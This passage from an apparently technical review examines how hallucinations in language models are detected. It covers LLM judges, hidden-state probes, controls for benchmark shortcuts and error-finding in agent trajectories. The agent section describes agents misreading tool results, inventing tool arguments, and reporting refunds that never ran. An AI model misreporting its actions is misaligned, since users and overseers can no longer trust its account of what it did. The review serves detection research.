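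Human raters make mistakes too, and they disagree about what counts as an error. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) had 11 annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, mark errors in ten models' summaries of 75 short passages. Before the annotators discussed their disagreements, their agreement could be as low as 0 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the published annotations, alpha was 0.749 for summaries that were either clearly consistent or clearly bad. Including "benign" errors, which are claims missing from the passage but supported by common knowledge, lowered it to 0.679, and including "questionable" errors lowered it to 0.582.

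The answer 1998 shows why agreement is hard. Under FaithBench's definitions, it is a bad error because it contradicts the document, but it could also be benign because common knowledge supports it. Bao and colleagues count benign summaries as good when they score detectors, so a detector that flagged the contradiction could be penalized if the annotators had called it benign.

The best detector on FaithBench was a prompted GPT-4o that split summaries into claims. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on good summaries and its accuracy on bad ones, was 62.3%, while guessing yields 50%. FaithBench chose passages on which popular detectors disagreed, so this score doesn't show how well detectors do on ordinary summaries. The passages came from a leaderboard run by the software company Vectara, which has since replaced its dataset because the best models' scores had become too close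 together.

A judge does much better when it is given examples of how people labelled similar cases. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, gave a judge nine other summaries of the same passage, with human annotations. On a version of FaithBench without the benign and questionable summaries, o3-mini's balanced accuracy rose from at most 68.8% to 84.0%. The examples may have helped by showing what the annotators counted as an error, or simply by showing mistakes that several models made. The method requires people to annotate summaries of the same document first, so it suits a fixed benchmark better than a deployed system.

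### Reading an observer's hidden states

A detector can use an observer model's hidden state instead of asking the model for a verdict. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) gave an observer model a passage followed by a sentence that another model had written. They trained a linear probe on the observer's hidden state at the sentence's final full stop to predict whether the passage supported the sentence.

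They used 1,000 examples from each of two news datasets. A version of GPT-4.1 wrote both the supported and the unsupported sentences. They also created ContraTales, a set of 2,000 short stories in which the last sentence may contradict the first. In one story, a bald character goes for a haircut. With observers from the Gemma 2 family, the probe had F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.99 on the news datasets. On ContraTales, it scored 0.75 with a 9-billion-parameter observer and 0.84 with a 27-billion-parameter one.

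The ContraTales results are more relevant to contradictions but less impressive than they look. If half the stories contain a contradiction, a detector that flags every story gets an F1 of 0.67. The lookback ratios of Chuang and colleagues, which measure attention to the context, scored only 0.48. In the news datasets, GPT-4.1 wrote the bad sentences under instructions to invent a detail, so a probe might learn to recognize that kind of writing. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the scores.

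They also tested whether the probe's direction affects what a model writes. They added it at various strengths to the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B as the model began to summarize news, and generated 128 summaries at each strength. Pushing hard one way led to hallucinations in 86% of summaries, as judged by GPT-4.1, with repetition in under 5%. Pushing hard the other way led to hallucinations in only 35%, but repetition in 84%.

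The direction affects the output, but the repetition suggests it may not represent faithfulness. A model that keeps repeating itself has fewer chances to add something false. The researchers also ran the probe on a million unrelated texts, and the lowest-scoring ones were consistently repetitive. The direction may therefore partly measure how much new material a text contains. Such a measure would work well for detecting invented details in news but less well for detecting contradictions, which fits the difference in scores.

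### Probes trained on human labels

Rathmayr and colleagues applied the same idea in October 2026 to errors that people had marked in real model answers. They gave an observer the retrieved passages, the question and the response, and averaged its hidden states from a layer near the middle over the response's tokens. They reduced this average to 512 numbers and trained a linear probe on RAGTruth's 15,090 training responses. Without that reduction, or a stronger penalty on large weights, the probe nearly memorized the training set. For the largest observer, the AUROC was 0.9995 on the training set and 0.801 on the test set.

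In a preliminary test, reading only the second-last token of the response did much worse than averaging across positions, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.70 compared with 0.73 to 0.80. O'Neill and colleagues could rely on the final full stop because they were judging a single sentence, but in a longer response an error may be far from the end.

The researchers tried four observers with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, and compared them with other detectors on RAGTruth's 2,700 test responses:

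| Detector | AUROC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The four observers, asked for a verdict | 0.418–0.728 | 0.239 (smallest observer only) |
| MiniCheck | 0.663 | 0.577 |
| LettuceDetect, large version | 0.864 | 0.792 |
| Probes on the four observers | 0.879–0.894 | 0.738–0.763 |
| Probe on the largest observer, with LettuceDetect | 0.924 | 0.820 |

The result for MiniCheck probably understates what entailment models can do, because Rathmayr and colleagues used a version with 770 million parameters and gave it whole responses. The 7-billion-parameter version had a macro-F1 of 86.9 on the RAGTruth claims that Si and colleagues used.

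The combined score in the bottom row is

s = 0.45 s_L + 0.55 s_P

where s_L is the highest score that LettuceDetect gives any token and s_P is the probe's probability that the response is bad. If LettuceDetect gives one token 0.9 and the probe gives the response 0.3, the result is 0.57, just enough for a flag. The researchers chose these weights using the test responses, but equal weights gave almost the same AUROC.

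The two detectors may work well together because LettuceDetect looks for one bad token while the probe averages over the response. The largest observer's probe had its greatest advantage over LettuceDetect on summaries (0.838 to 0.746), even though averaging should make a single wrong year harder to detect in a long summary. The probe must therefore detect something other than obviously unsupported words.

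The probe's F1 fell to about 0.40 on responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, about 10% of which contain errors. A detector would get that score if it caught 60% of the bad responses and 30% of its flags were correct. Some of the fall comes from the lower error rate, but the probe was also worse at ranking bad responses above good ones, with an AUROC of 0.81 for GPT-4 and 0.82 for GPT-3.5. Combining it with LettuceDetect raised the F1 to 0.56–0.58. These figures are a better guide than the overall 0.82 for current models, which often make fewer errors.

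O'Neill and colleagues applied a linear probe to a single run of a frozen model that had not written the response, and called this the "observer paradigm". MiniCheck already needed only one run and no knowledge of where the text came from, although O'Neill and colleagues claimed to have the first such detector. More than a year after their work, in 2026, Rathmayr and colleagues also probed a separate model, and wrote that they knew of no earlier work that did so. The main contributions of the 2026 paper are its tests on human-labelled errors and on responses from six models, and its comparison with the observer's own verdict.

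### Does the observer detect errors that its verdict misses?

For each of the four observers, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.166 higher than the verdict's. Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information that the verdict leaves out.

A bias towards one answer can't explain this gap. The smallest observer almost never answered "yes" when asked whether part of the response lacked support, which explains its F1 of 0.239. But AUROC depends only on how the responses rank by their probability of "yes", so a uniform bias wouldn't lower it.

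A poor prompt partly explains the low scores. The researchers wrote one prompt and didn't adjust it for any model, so they describe the verdict scores as lower bounds. With that prompt, Llama-3.1-8B did worse than guessing. Tamber and colleagues tried three other prompts on RAGTruth's summaries with a Llama model of the same size, and the model reached a balanced accuracy of 63% to 69%.

The probes also learned RAGTruth's particular conventions from 15,090 labelled responses, while the verdicts came from a prompted model that had no examples of those conventions. Training can improve verdicts too. FaithLens trained Llama-3.1-8B on other public datasets and raised its macro-F1 on the RAGTruth claims from 52.0 to 86.8.

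LettuceDetect is a fairer comparison because it was trained on the same labels as the probes. It came within 0.03 of the best probe, with far fewer parameters than any of the observers. Most of the gap between the probe and the verdict therefore probably comes from training, with a smaller part from reading hidden states. To measure that smaller part, researchers could train an observer to give verdicts on the same 15,090 responses and compare it with its own probe.

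The hidden states contain useful information, since a linear probe can't do much computation of its own. It is less clear that this information is about *contradictions*, because most errors in RAGTruth are unsupported additions, and a probe could also use features that merely tend to accompany errors. Response length alone has an AUROC of 0.664. The largest observer's probe still scored 0.881 when the researchers compared only responses of similar length, so length isn't the main explanation. Excluding one model's responses from training also made little difference to the scores on that model, so the probe isn't just recognizing the style of particular models.

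Without further training, the probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on answers to questions in another dataset, HaluEval. They scored 0.68 to 0.80 on its dialogue and only 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries, even though RAGTruth includes summaries. The next section covers the separate tests needed to show whether such probes use the document at all.

### Where second readers fail

Long documents are difficult for all of these methods. Half of FaithBench's passages have between 106 and 380 words. The observers in the October 2026 experiment accept up to 4,096 tokens, and RAGTruth's longest test input fills about two thirds of that, so nobody knows how well the probes work on longer inputs. The researchers cut any excess from the end of the input, where the response is, so if the document is long, they could cut the text that the observer should check. FACTS Grounding has documents of up to 32,000 tokens,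 and its judges were unreliable.

Dividing the document into windows helps, but small windows separate evidence that belongs together. RT4CHART's precision was 0.64 to 0.68 with windows of 15 sentences and about 0.77 with windows of 25 or more.

Claims that combine facts from several passages cause related problems. HoVer is a set of such claims, and the verifiers mostly scored below their averages on it. MiniCheck had a macro-F1 of 74.9 on HoVer, and FaithLens and GPT-5.2 both had 82.9. A verifier that misses the connection would reject the correct claim that Google went public in 2004. The reverse error is also possible. If one paragraph gives 2001 and another gives 2003, a window can support the answer 2001 while another contradicts it. RT4CHART's rule for combining windows then labels the claim contradicted, and the final check has to work out that the document contradicts itself. (When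 the context is an agent's record of its work, much of the evidence is tool output, which a later section discusses.)

The second reader's own memory may be the most serious problem for detecting overrides. *HalluScan* instructs its judge to use both the context and "general knowledge". All four claims in the answer about Google are true in the real world. A judge that accepted general knowledge as support would therefore score the answer 1 instead of 0.5, and miss both the contradiction and the unsupported addition.

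Telling the judge to use only the document may not fully prevent this. GPT-4o was asked only to compare two answers, but it rejected the motor-oil advice as dangerous. In the experiment by Tamber and colleagues, o3-mini had annotated examples in its prompt but still passed 50 of the 84 summaries whose worst errors were benign. These errors were additions that common knowledge supported but the passages didn't contain. Some of these cases may just reflect disagreement about what counts as an error.

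Two models trained on similar text often share memories. If a strong memory of 1998 leads the first model to ignore the document, the same memory could make the second model more likely to accept the answer. Their errors would then coincide on well-known facts, where a second check is most needed. The second model still has an advantage, because it only has to compare the date in the answer with the date in the document.

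Probes may have the same weakness, because a probe trained on mostly accurate documents can learn to detect whether an answer is true instead of whether it is faithful to its document. None of the benchmark scores above measure performance only on answers that are true but contradict their document. Researchers could test this directly by pairing each of FaithEval's counterfactual passages with the answer that common knowledge supports, and counting how often each verifier or probe accepts that answer.

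## Do detectors that read internal states use the document at all?

A detector can do well on a benchmark without comparing the answers with their documents. Suppose someone builds a test set by collecting correct answers and having a language model rewrite half of them to include an error. The rewritten answers will probably differ from the originals in small ways, such as being slightly longer, and a probe can learn to recognize those differences. A probe that relied on them would be useless in the Google case, because the wording of the answer 1998 doesn't reveal that the document gives 2001.

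If most of the errors come from one task or one model, a detector can also score well by recognizing that task or that model's writing. Hidden states carry information about length, style, task and model as well as about the document, so a high score doesn't show which of these a probe uses.

Researchers who build fact-checking systems ran into this problem years earlier. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained a classifier on FEVER, a set of claims with evidence for or against them, but hid the evidence. It still labeled 61.7% of the claims correctly, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same label. One reason was that people often wrote false claims by adding a negation. In the training data, 83% of the claims containing "did not" had the label "refuted".

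### Four controls

Researchers can test for such shortcuts in four ways:

1. Hide the document. Run the model on the question and answer alone, and train a new probe on the resulting hidden states. If it does nearly as well as the original, the benchmark barely requires the document.
2. Hide the question too. The difference between this score and the previous one is what the question contributes. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) points out that a detector may simply learn to predict a correct answer whenever it recognizes a yes-or-no question.
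3. Shuffle the labels and train again. A probe that still scores above 0.5 on held-out answers must be benefiting from a leak between the training and test data.
4. Test the original probe on another dataset, where the same shortcuts may not work.

Shuffling is the weakest of these controls because it breaks every link to the labels, including the link from style, so a probe that detects only style will pass. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which concerns reasoning rather than documents, uses a more informative version that shuffles labels only within groups. The control probe can still learn which groups have more errors, so the original probe's lead over it measures what the original probe detects within a group. On RAGTruth, the natural groups would be the three tasks.

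### Hiding everything except the answer

In *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, Magata and Shimomura applied the first two controls to probes on hidden states and on logit-lens predictions. They ran supplied answers through a model in three conditions: by themselves, with the question, and with both the question and the document.

On PHANTOM, a set of questions about long financial documents, the probe with the full input reached an AUPRC of 0.97. This is the area under the precision-recall curve, and a detector that guesses gets a score equal to the share of bad answers. The answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the probe's gain over that baseline. If half the answers were bad, for example, the baseline would be 0.5 and the answer-only score would be

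0.5 + 0.806 × (0.97 − 0.5) ≈ 0.88

The question and document together would then add only about 0.09.

The result was more extreme on a test set where Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the wrong answers, with the answer alone doing nearly as well as the full input. On TruthfulQA, where people wrote the answers and there is no document, the answer alone was much less informative. This suggests that the main giveaway is how language models write deliberately wrong answers. Tests with shuffled labels and with answers replaced by hashes indicated that the signal came from the natural wording of the answers, not from a simple leak.

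The 80.6% measures how much of the benchmark a detector can solve without the document. The full probe may still use the document on that portion, since the wording and the document could both reveal the same error. Magata and Shimomura describe the remaining gain as small but real, and conclude that the probe uses a mixture of signals. Contradictions like the Google one could all be in that remainder, but the average score wouldn't show whether the probe catches them.

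### Recognizing the task

A different shortcut affects RAGTruth. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, reran ReDeEP, the detector that monitors copying heads and feed-forward layers, separately on each of RAGTruth's tasks. For Llama2-7B, the published rates imply these counts:

| Task | Responses with errors | ReDeEP's AUROC |
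|---|---|---|
| Business descriptions | 123 of 150 | 0.395 |
| Question answering | 52 of 150 | 0.636 |
| Summaries | 51 of 150 | 0.577 |
| All together | 226 of 450 | 0.732 |

The overall score is higher than the score on any one task because the business descriptions have far more errors. To test how much this helps, the researchers tried a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. The rule catches 123 of the 226 bad responses (54.4%) and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 good ones (12.1%). For a yes-or-no rule, AUROC is the average of the share of bad responses it flags and the share of good ones it passes:

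(0.544 + 0.879) / 2 ≈ 0.712

SAPLMA, semantic entropy probes and ReDeEP scored between 0.704 and 0.746 on the same responses, so a rule that doesn't use the answer does about as well as a trained probe.

The counts also show where ReDeEP's score comes from. Of the pairs of good and bad responses that AUROC compares, 73% come from different tasks. If the per-task results use the same scores as the overall one, ReDeEP ranks about 55% of the pairs within a task correctly, and about 80% of the pairs from different tasks. (The 0.395 for business descriptions is imprecise, because it rests on only 27 good responses.)

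Dubanowska and colleagues also trained a linear probe to detect whether the prompt contained JSON, the format RAGTruth uses for its business records. The probe was right every time. This shows that a probe could use the shortcut, but not that any particular probe does.

Task differences can't explain every good result on RAGTruth. Within individual tasks, Rathmayr and colleagues' observer probes scored 0.86 to 0.88 on business descriptions, 0.86 to 0.87 on question answering and 0.77 to 0.84 on summaries. Length isn't the main explanation either, so the probes must detect something else in the responses, which could still be wording that gives away an unsupported claim. Training the same probes without the passages would show how much the passages add.

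### Answers planted in the prompt

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) looked for shortcuts on a larger scale, with 22 detection methods, 12 open models and six test datasets. It found that four of the datasets (HaluEval, TruthfulQA, a medical set and a legal set) put both a correct and a wrong answer in the model's prompt.

A control that compared the wording of the wrong and correct answers, without using a model's internal states, scored 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal set, and about 0.7 on the other two. The control probably exaggerates the problem because it has access to the reference answer, which a correct answer matches automatically. No detector would have the reference answer in use.

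A second experiment gives better evidence. The paper's own probe, DRIFT, reads how hidden states change between layers, and it scored 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers. When the model wrote its own answers to the same kind of question, DRIFT scored 0.62. Part of the drop may instead be because a model's own mistakes are subtler than the ones ChatGPT wrote for HaluEval.

On HaluBench, where the prompt doesn't contain the answers, DRIFT and SAPLMA both scored 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B. Hussain and Kantarcioglu present this as genuine detection. They report in their summary that the wording control performed at chance, but in their detailed results it scored 0.77 on HaluBench. Wording may therefore explain a good part of the detectors' success here too.

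Their conclusion about RAGTruth is less convincing. They report that all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 there, but their detailed results include scores of 0.39 and 0.78. They also used only 500 responses and kept a fifth for testing, which left about 400 to train each probe. Rathmayr and colleagues had 15,090, and their probes did far better.

### A single average difference

If most probes detect something simple, the geometry of the hidden states might show it. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, studied three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on TruthfulQA and two sets of dialogue, using supplied pairs of good and bad answers. They averaged the hidden states of the good answers to get μ₀ and those of the bad answers to get μ₁. The difference,

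δ = μ₁ − μ₀

is the mean shift. They then removed it from every hidden state h,

h′ = h − (h · u) u

where u is δ scaled to length 1. A new probe on the result scored 0.499, which is chance. A score based only on h · u, the position along the shift, was 0.834. A full probe scored 0.952.

The drop to chance follows almost automatically from the method, so it isn't strong evidence that a single direction carries the whole signal. Once the researchers remove δ, the good and bad answers have the same average hidden state. Any weights w then give both groups the same average score, which leaves a linear probe with essentially nothing to learn, however many separate features had distinguished the groups. The score of 0.834 is more informative. One direction provides about three quarters of the full probe's gain over chance, so the mean shift carries most of the signal but not nearly all of it.

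A simple signal could still come from comparing the answer with the document, since a model might well record the result along one direction. That direction should then be similar across datasets that include documents. The mean shifts from different datasets were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.12. Lee and colleagues suggest that each kind of hallucination has its own direction, but differences in how people built the datasets would have the same effect. The average also includes TruthfulQA, which has no documents, so it can't separate these explanations.

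The direction also failed on answers the model had written itself. On TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B, a probe scored 0.943 on supplied answers, but the mean shift computed from those answers scored 0.477 on 817 answers the model wrote. A probe trained on the model's own answers might have done better. Still, a detector's score on supplied answers is a poor guide to how it will perform on a model's own writing.

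Lee and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. Answer length scored at most 0.61 and shuffled labels gave 0.500, but neither test would reveal a difference in style.

### Do the probes transfer?

When Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on Llama2-7B's answers to SQuAD questions, none did much better than guessing. ReDeEP scored 0.516 and SAPLMA 0.552. ReDeEP doesn't train a probe, but its settings didn't carry over well either. On Dolly, another set of questions with documents, it scored 0.501 with settings chosen on RAGTruth and 0.622 with settings chosen on Dolly.

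Their linear probes had an AUROC of 0.514 on SQuAD, but this may be too low. The probes' AUROCs are close to the average of their accuracies on good and bad answers, which suggests that the researchers calculated them from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. A probe that ranked new answers well but flagged nearly all of them would then get about 0.5. The results for ReDeEP and SAPLMA don't have this pattern, so the general conclusion probably holds for the methods tested.

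Later experiments found similar losses. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested classifiers that read individual neurons whose activity predicts errors. Across five models, the classifiers' average score was 0.783 within a subject domain and 0.563 in other domains. For some pairs of domains the score was below 0.5, so activity that predicted errors in one domain predicted correct answers in the other.

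*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of internal signal on seven datasets. Raw hidden states and attention, including the lookback ratio, worked best when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. That advantage shrank on new datasets, especially when the format changed, such as from short answers to multiple choice. Compact summaries of the internal states, such as how widely they vary, kept more of their accuracy. More complex probes generally transferred worse than linear ones, as one would expect if they had learned quirks of the training data. The experiments measured whether answers were correct, not whether they agreed with a document.

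Some detectors do transfer. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes one that measures how hidden states respond to changes in the input. The researchers trained it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested it without adjustment on DROP, which asks about passages. The detector scored 0.85 with Mistral and about 0.72 on average across models. *LLM Robustness under Extended Contexts* reports that probes trained on single trivia questions still worked when the question came late in a long conversation. Srey and colleagues also found some useful signal when they applied probes trained on short benchmark questions to open-ended descriptions of people, films and places.

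This is good evidence that probes learn more than the quirks of one dataset, but weaker evidence that they use documents. A detector trained on trivia has had little chance to learn what a contradicted document looks like, so its success on DROP more likely reflects a general sign of error, such as uncertainty. As explained in earlier sections, that kind of signal can miss an override.

Another way to test what a probe detects is to check whether it can locate the error. If it reacts to a conflict between 1998 and 2001, its score should change at or soon after the date. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that linear probes on hidden states scored 0.54 to 0.57 at marking wrong words, while a probe that used the order of the hidden states scored 0.64. The paper's explanation is that a model's internal states don't reliably register its own errors.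 The result doesn't establish this, because the hidden state at a wrong word may come too early to reflect a comparison with the document. But the result does suggest that many successful probes detect the general character of a response rather than an error in any particular claim.

### Keeping the answer and changing the document

*LatentAudit* takes an approach that could avoid giveaways in the answer. Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, average a model's hidden states over eight distinctive words of the answer to get a. A separate model turns the document into another list of numbers, and a fitted linear map converts this into a list d of the same length as a. The score is the Mahalanobis distance

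D = √[(a − d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − d)]

where Σ describes how the numbers normally vary together. A difference counts for more if it lies in a direction that seldom varies. With Llama-3-8B on medical questions, the score separated faithful from contradicted answers with an AUROC of 0.942.

To create contradictions, the researchers replaced the document. In one example, the answer is always that a therapy reduces mortality:

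| Document | Distance | Verdict, with a threshold of about 5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The therapy significantly reduced mortality | 3.2 | Pass |
| The therapy was evaluated in 100 patients | 5.9 | Reject |
| The therapy had no effect on mortality | 7.8 | Reject |
| Patients received a placebo | 8.5 | Reject |

The answer is the same in every row, so its wording can't explain the differences in score. The example is therefore evidence that the score depends on the document. If the whole test set were built this way, a detector that read only the answers would score exactly 0.5.

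The detector could still depend on the document without comparing it with the answer. The contradicting documents had to be written or selected and may differ from the originals in style, so a detector could learn to recognize replaced documents. A control that hides the answer would test this, but the paper doesn't report one. The concern is more serious because the method relies heavily on the fitted map. Without the map, the AUROC was 0.648.

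It is also unclear how many of the tests kept the answer fixed. In the main description, the researchers replace the document, but an appendix describes contradictions made by swapping a name in the answer, which could again leave clues that a detector can use without the document. Even if the answers stayed fixed, the model wrote them while reading a document that supported them. The experiment therefore tests whether detectors can spot a mismatch, but not whether they can spot the model's own error of overriding a document it was given.

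### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. *LatentAudit* uses models of 7 to 8 billion, and Srey and colleagues use models of 4 to 12 billion. Researchers need access to a model's weights, so only the companies that make the leading commercial models can study them this way.

The few results from larger models are mixed. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with supplied answers, the AUROC rose from between 0.86 and 0.91 for models below 2 billion parameters to nearly 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that DRIFT generally did better with larger models on TruthfulQA, scoring 0.59 with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma and 0.81 with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen, but that size made little difference on HaluBench.

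A higher score in a larger model doesn't show whether the detector uses the document. A larger model probably compares texts better, but it probably also represents style in more detail, which would make shortcuts easier for the detector to learn. Researchers would have to repeat the controls at each model size.

### Crossing documents and answers

The best test is to pair identical answers with both supporting and contradicting documents. Take two documents that differ only in Google's founding year, and pair each with both answers:

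| | Answer: 1998 | Answer: 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Document gives 1998 | Supported | Contradicted |
| Document gives 2001 | Contradicted | Supported |

Each answer is right once and wrong once, so a detector that reads only the answer gains nothing. The same goes for a detector that reads only the document. Even adding the two kinds of information together doesn't help. Suppose that a detector's score is f(answer) + g(document). The total for the two supported cases is then

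f(1998) + g(1998 document) + f(2001) + g(2001 document)

and the total for the two contradicted cases is exactly the same. Such a detector can't rank both contradictions above both supported answers. To do that, its score must depend on how the document and answer fit together.

Schuster and colleagues built a set like this for fact-checking, with 956 pairs of claims and evidence. The best system from the FEVER competition fell from 81.8% accuracy on the original supported and refuted claims to 58.7% on the new pairs, where guessing would give 50%. That system is old, but the size of the drop shows that a standard benchmark can miss a serious weakness.

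The scoring should also require the detector to get both versions right. *SciTrue* (2026) describes a competition that scores systems this way on scientific claims. Each claim comes with its original table or figure and a slightly altered copy, and a system gets credit only if it accepts the claim with the original and rejects it with the altered copy. A system that always gives the same verdict would be right on half the individual items but would get no credit for any pair.

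A test would need to account for the detector's memory of the facts. With real facts, a model may treat a true answer, such as 1998, as correct from memory without using the document. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), which studies a different way of giving documents to models, replaces one fact in each pair of documents with two invented values, so memory can't help. A separate set contradicts well-known facts. Running a detector on both sets would show whether it can compare an answer with the document at all, and whether a strong memory interferes.

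The other problem is word matching. A program could pass the simple version above by checking whether the answer's year appears anywhere in the document. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) reduced this problem by having people write claims without copying exact words and values where possible. Another solution is to put both years in both documents, so that one gives 1998 for the founding and 2001 for the first overseas office, and the other gives the reverse. A detector would then have to match the year to the right event, which would also test it on misreadings.

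Supplied answers are fine for testing observer models, which always read text they didn't write. For probes on the model that wrote the answer, researchers should also collect natural cases. They could give a model each document in turn and keep the questions where it answers 1998 both times. The model would have written the same words itself each time, but one document would support the answer and the other would contradict it. If a probe still gave the contradicted answer a higher score, the difference could only have come from the document. To rule out a reaction to the document alone, the set would need as many questions where the model gives the altered answer both times, though these will be harder to find.

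## How is faithfulness checked when the context is an agent's record of its work?

An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools such as a search engine or an order database and reading what they return. After a few steps, its context holds the user's instructions, the tool definitions, the results of earlier calls and everything the model has written. A document stays fixed while a model summarizes it, but an agent adds to its own record as it works, so later steps can rely on earlier mistakes.

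Suppose a customer asks an agent for a refund on a pair of headphones:

| Step | What the agent does | What the tool returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the customer's orders for headphones | Order 48172 |
| 2 | Looks up order 48127 | Order 48127: delivered, $240 |
| 3 | Refunds order 48127 | Refund of $240 issued on order 48127 |
| 4 | Tells the customer about a $240 refund on order 48127 | – |

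The agent swapped two digits at step 2, so its call contradicts the result of step 1. That is the only contradiction. Steps 3 and 4 are faithful to what came just before them, and the final message agrees with two tool results, so someone who compared the message with the latest result would find nothing wrong. By the time the customer reads the message, the money has already gone out for the wrong order.

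A checker could sensibly accept only the user's messages and the tool results as evidence, not the agent's own text. It would still miss this error, because the order system returned a genuine record for the number it received. To catch the error, the checker would have to trace where each number first appeared, which would show that the tool supplied 48172 and that 48127 originated in the agent's own call.

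Uncertainty signals may also weaken after the first mistake. In the long answers that Chakrabarti studied, later false claims had lower semantic entropy than the first one. If the same happens with agents, semantic entropy will be lower at steps 3 and 4 than at step 2.

### How agents depart from their record

The swapped order number is a misread result, which is equivalent to misreading a document. An invented argument is a value in a tool call that has no source in the record. For example, the agent might skip the search and pass a plausible order number to the refund tool. This is an unsupported addition, but it is more dangerous than a stray remark in a summary because the tool acts on it.

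An agent's plan can also depend on an unsupported premise. The agent might assume that the shop accepts returns for 60 days when no limit has come from the user, the instructions or a tool, and it would then rely on that figure in later steps. If the instructions give 30 days but the agent assumes 60 because the model learned that figure from other shops' policies, the premise is an override.

An agent can report the result of a call that never ran, such as announcing a refund after only looking up the order. This is easier to establish than a made-up claim in an answer based on a document. A claim that the document doesn't mention may still be true, but a log of tool calls is normally complete. If the log has no refund call, the agent didn't issue a refund, and a simple program can search the log for the call.

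### Benchmarks for finding the error

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, collected 693 trajectories, or full records of an agent's steps, from seven agent systems. Most of the agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The tasks cover general knowledge, science, mathematics, everyday assistance and tool use, and the average trajectory has 7.6 steps. In 443 trajectories the final answer is wrong, and annotators marked the step responsible, which the benchmark defines as

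t* = the smallest t for which correcting step t would make the final answer right

In the refund example, correcting either step 2 or step 3 would send the money to the right order, so t* is 2.

The researchers then showed 13 models each task and trajectory and asked whether it contained an error and where the error began. The share of errors that some of the models located was:

| Model | All errors | Tool-use errors |
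|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% | 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5 | 32.7% | 4.9% |
| Random choice | 8.7% | 7.2% |

The paper's text gives 11.6% as the best model's score on tool-use errors, but in the detailed results that figure is the average of five commercial models. Longer trajectories were harder. GPT-5 located 40.3% of the errors in trajectories of up to five steps and 23.9% in those of 11 or more. Showing GPT-5 each trajectory one step at a time raised its overall score to 42.7% but used more than three times as many tokens.

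These scores probably understate what the models can do on ordinary trajectories. Before annotation, the researchers ran four models as judges and discarded every trajectory on which all four agreed, which removed the easy cases. Those four judges are also among the 13 models tested. The annotators also had the right answer and two model-written solutions, which the models did not have. Even with this help, the annotators initially agreed on the responsible step only 77.9% of the time.

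The label is a poor measure of faithfulness because it depends on whether the final answer is right. A mistake in algebra counts as an error, although it may not contradict anything in the record. Following a user's false statement also counts as an error, although it would be faithful. If an agent ignores its search results and gives the right answer from memory, the trajectory counts as clean.

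HaluCheck fits this case more closely. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built its agent part by taking real trajectories from five public collections and having language models insert errors into them. The errors are unsupported premises in plans, invented or misplaced arguments in tool calls, and tool results that the agent misreads, distorts or leaves out. This produced 6,743 pairs of original and altered trajectories in English and 8,291 in Chinese. Because the researchers know what changed, they know where each error begins.

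They then tested 14 models on a smaller, balanced sample. Models could answer "uncertain" for half credit, but rarely did. GPT-5.4 scored highest in English, at 72.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest in Chinese, at 64.6%. Guessing would score 50%. On altered English trajectories, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the first bad step 76% of the time, far above the scores in *AgentHallu*.

In Chinese, ten of the 14 models, including GPT-5.4, scored between 47% and 53%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored exactly 50% without ever answering "uncertain", which on a balanced sample means that it flagged original trajectories as often as altered ones. A model that can do the task in English shouldn't have to guess in Chinese, so the test set may partly explain the scores. Many of the original Chinese trajectories may contain errors but be labeled clean, though the researchers checked some of the data by hand.

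Inserted errors may also differ from natural ones. After a natural error, the later steps usually build on it, as in the refund example. If someone changes only one number in a finished trajectory, the change conflicts with the steps after it as well as those before it, which makes it easier to find. Qiu and colleagues report that models with higher scores on their benchmark tended to be better at detecting natural errors. But when they fine-tuned two small models on 5,000 of their pairs, the models improved on HaluCheck and got worse on agent trajectories from outside it. The small models had apparently learned something about how the researchers made the errors, as detectors of document errors often do.

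### Reading a tool call from the inside

A tool call is a convenient target for a probe because its fixed format lets a program find the tool's name and each argument, and because a detector can stop a bad call before it runs.

In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained such a probe for each of three open models. They used conversations that called for a calculation, such as a loan payment or a body mass index, and compared each model's tool call with a reference call from the dataset. Any mismatch in the tool or its arguments counted as an error. The probe is a small neural network that reads last-layer hidden states from the start of the tool's name, the arguments and the end of the call.

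The headline result is an accuracy of up to 86.4%, but most calls were correct, so a detector that approved every call would also do well:

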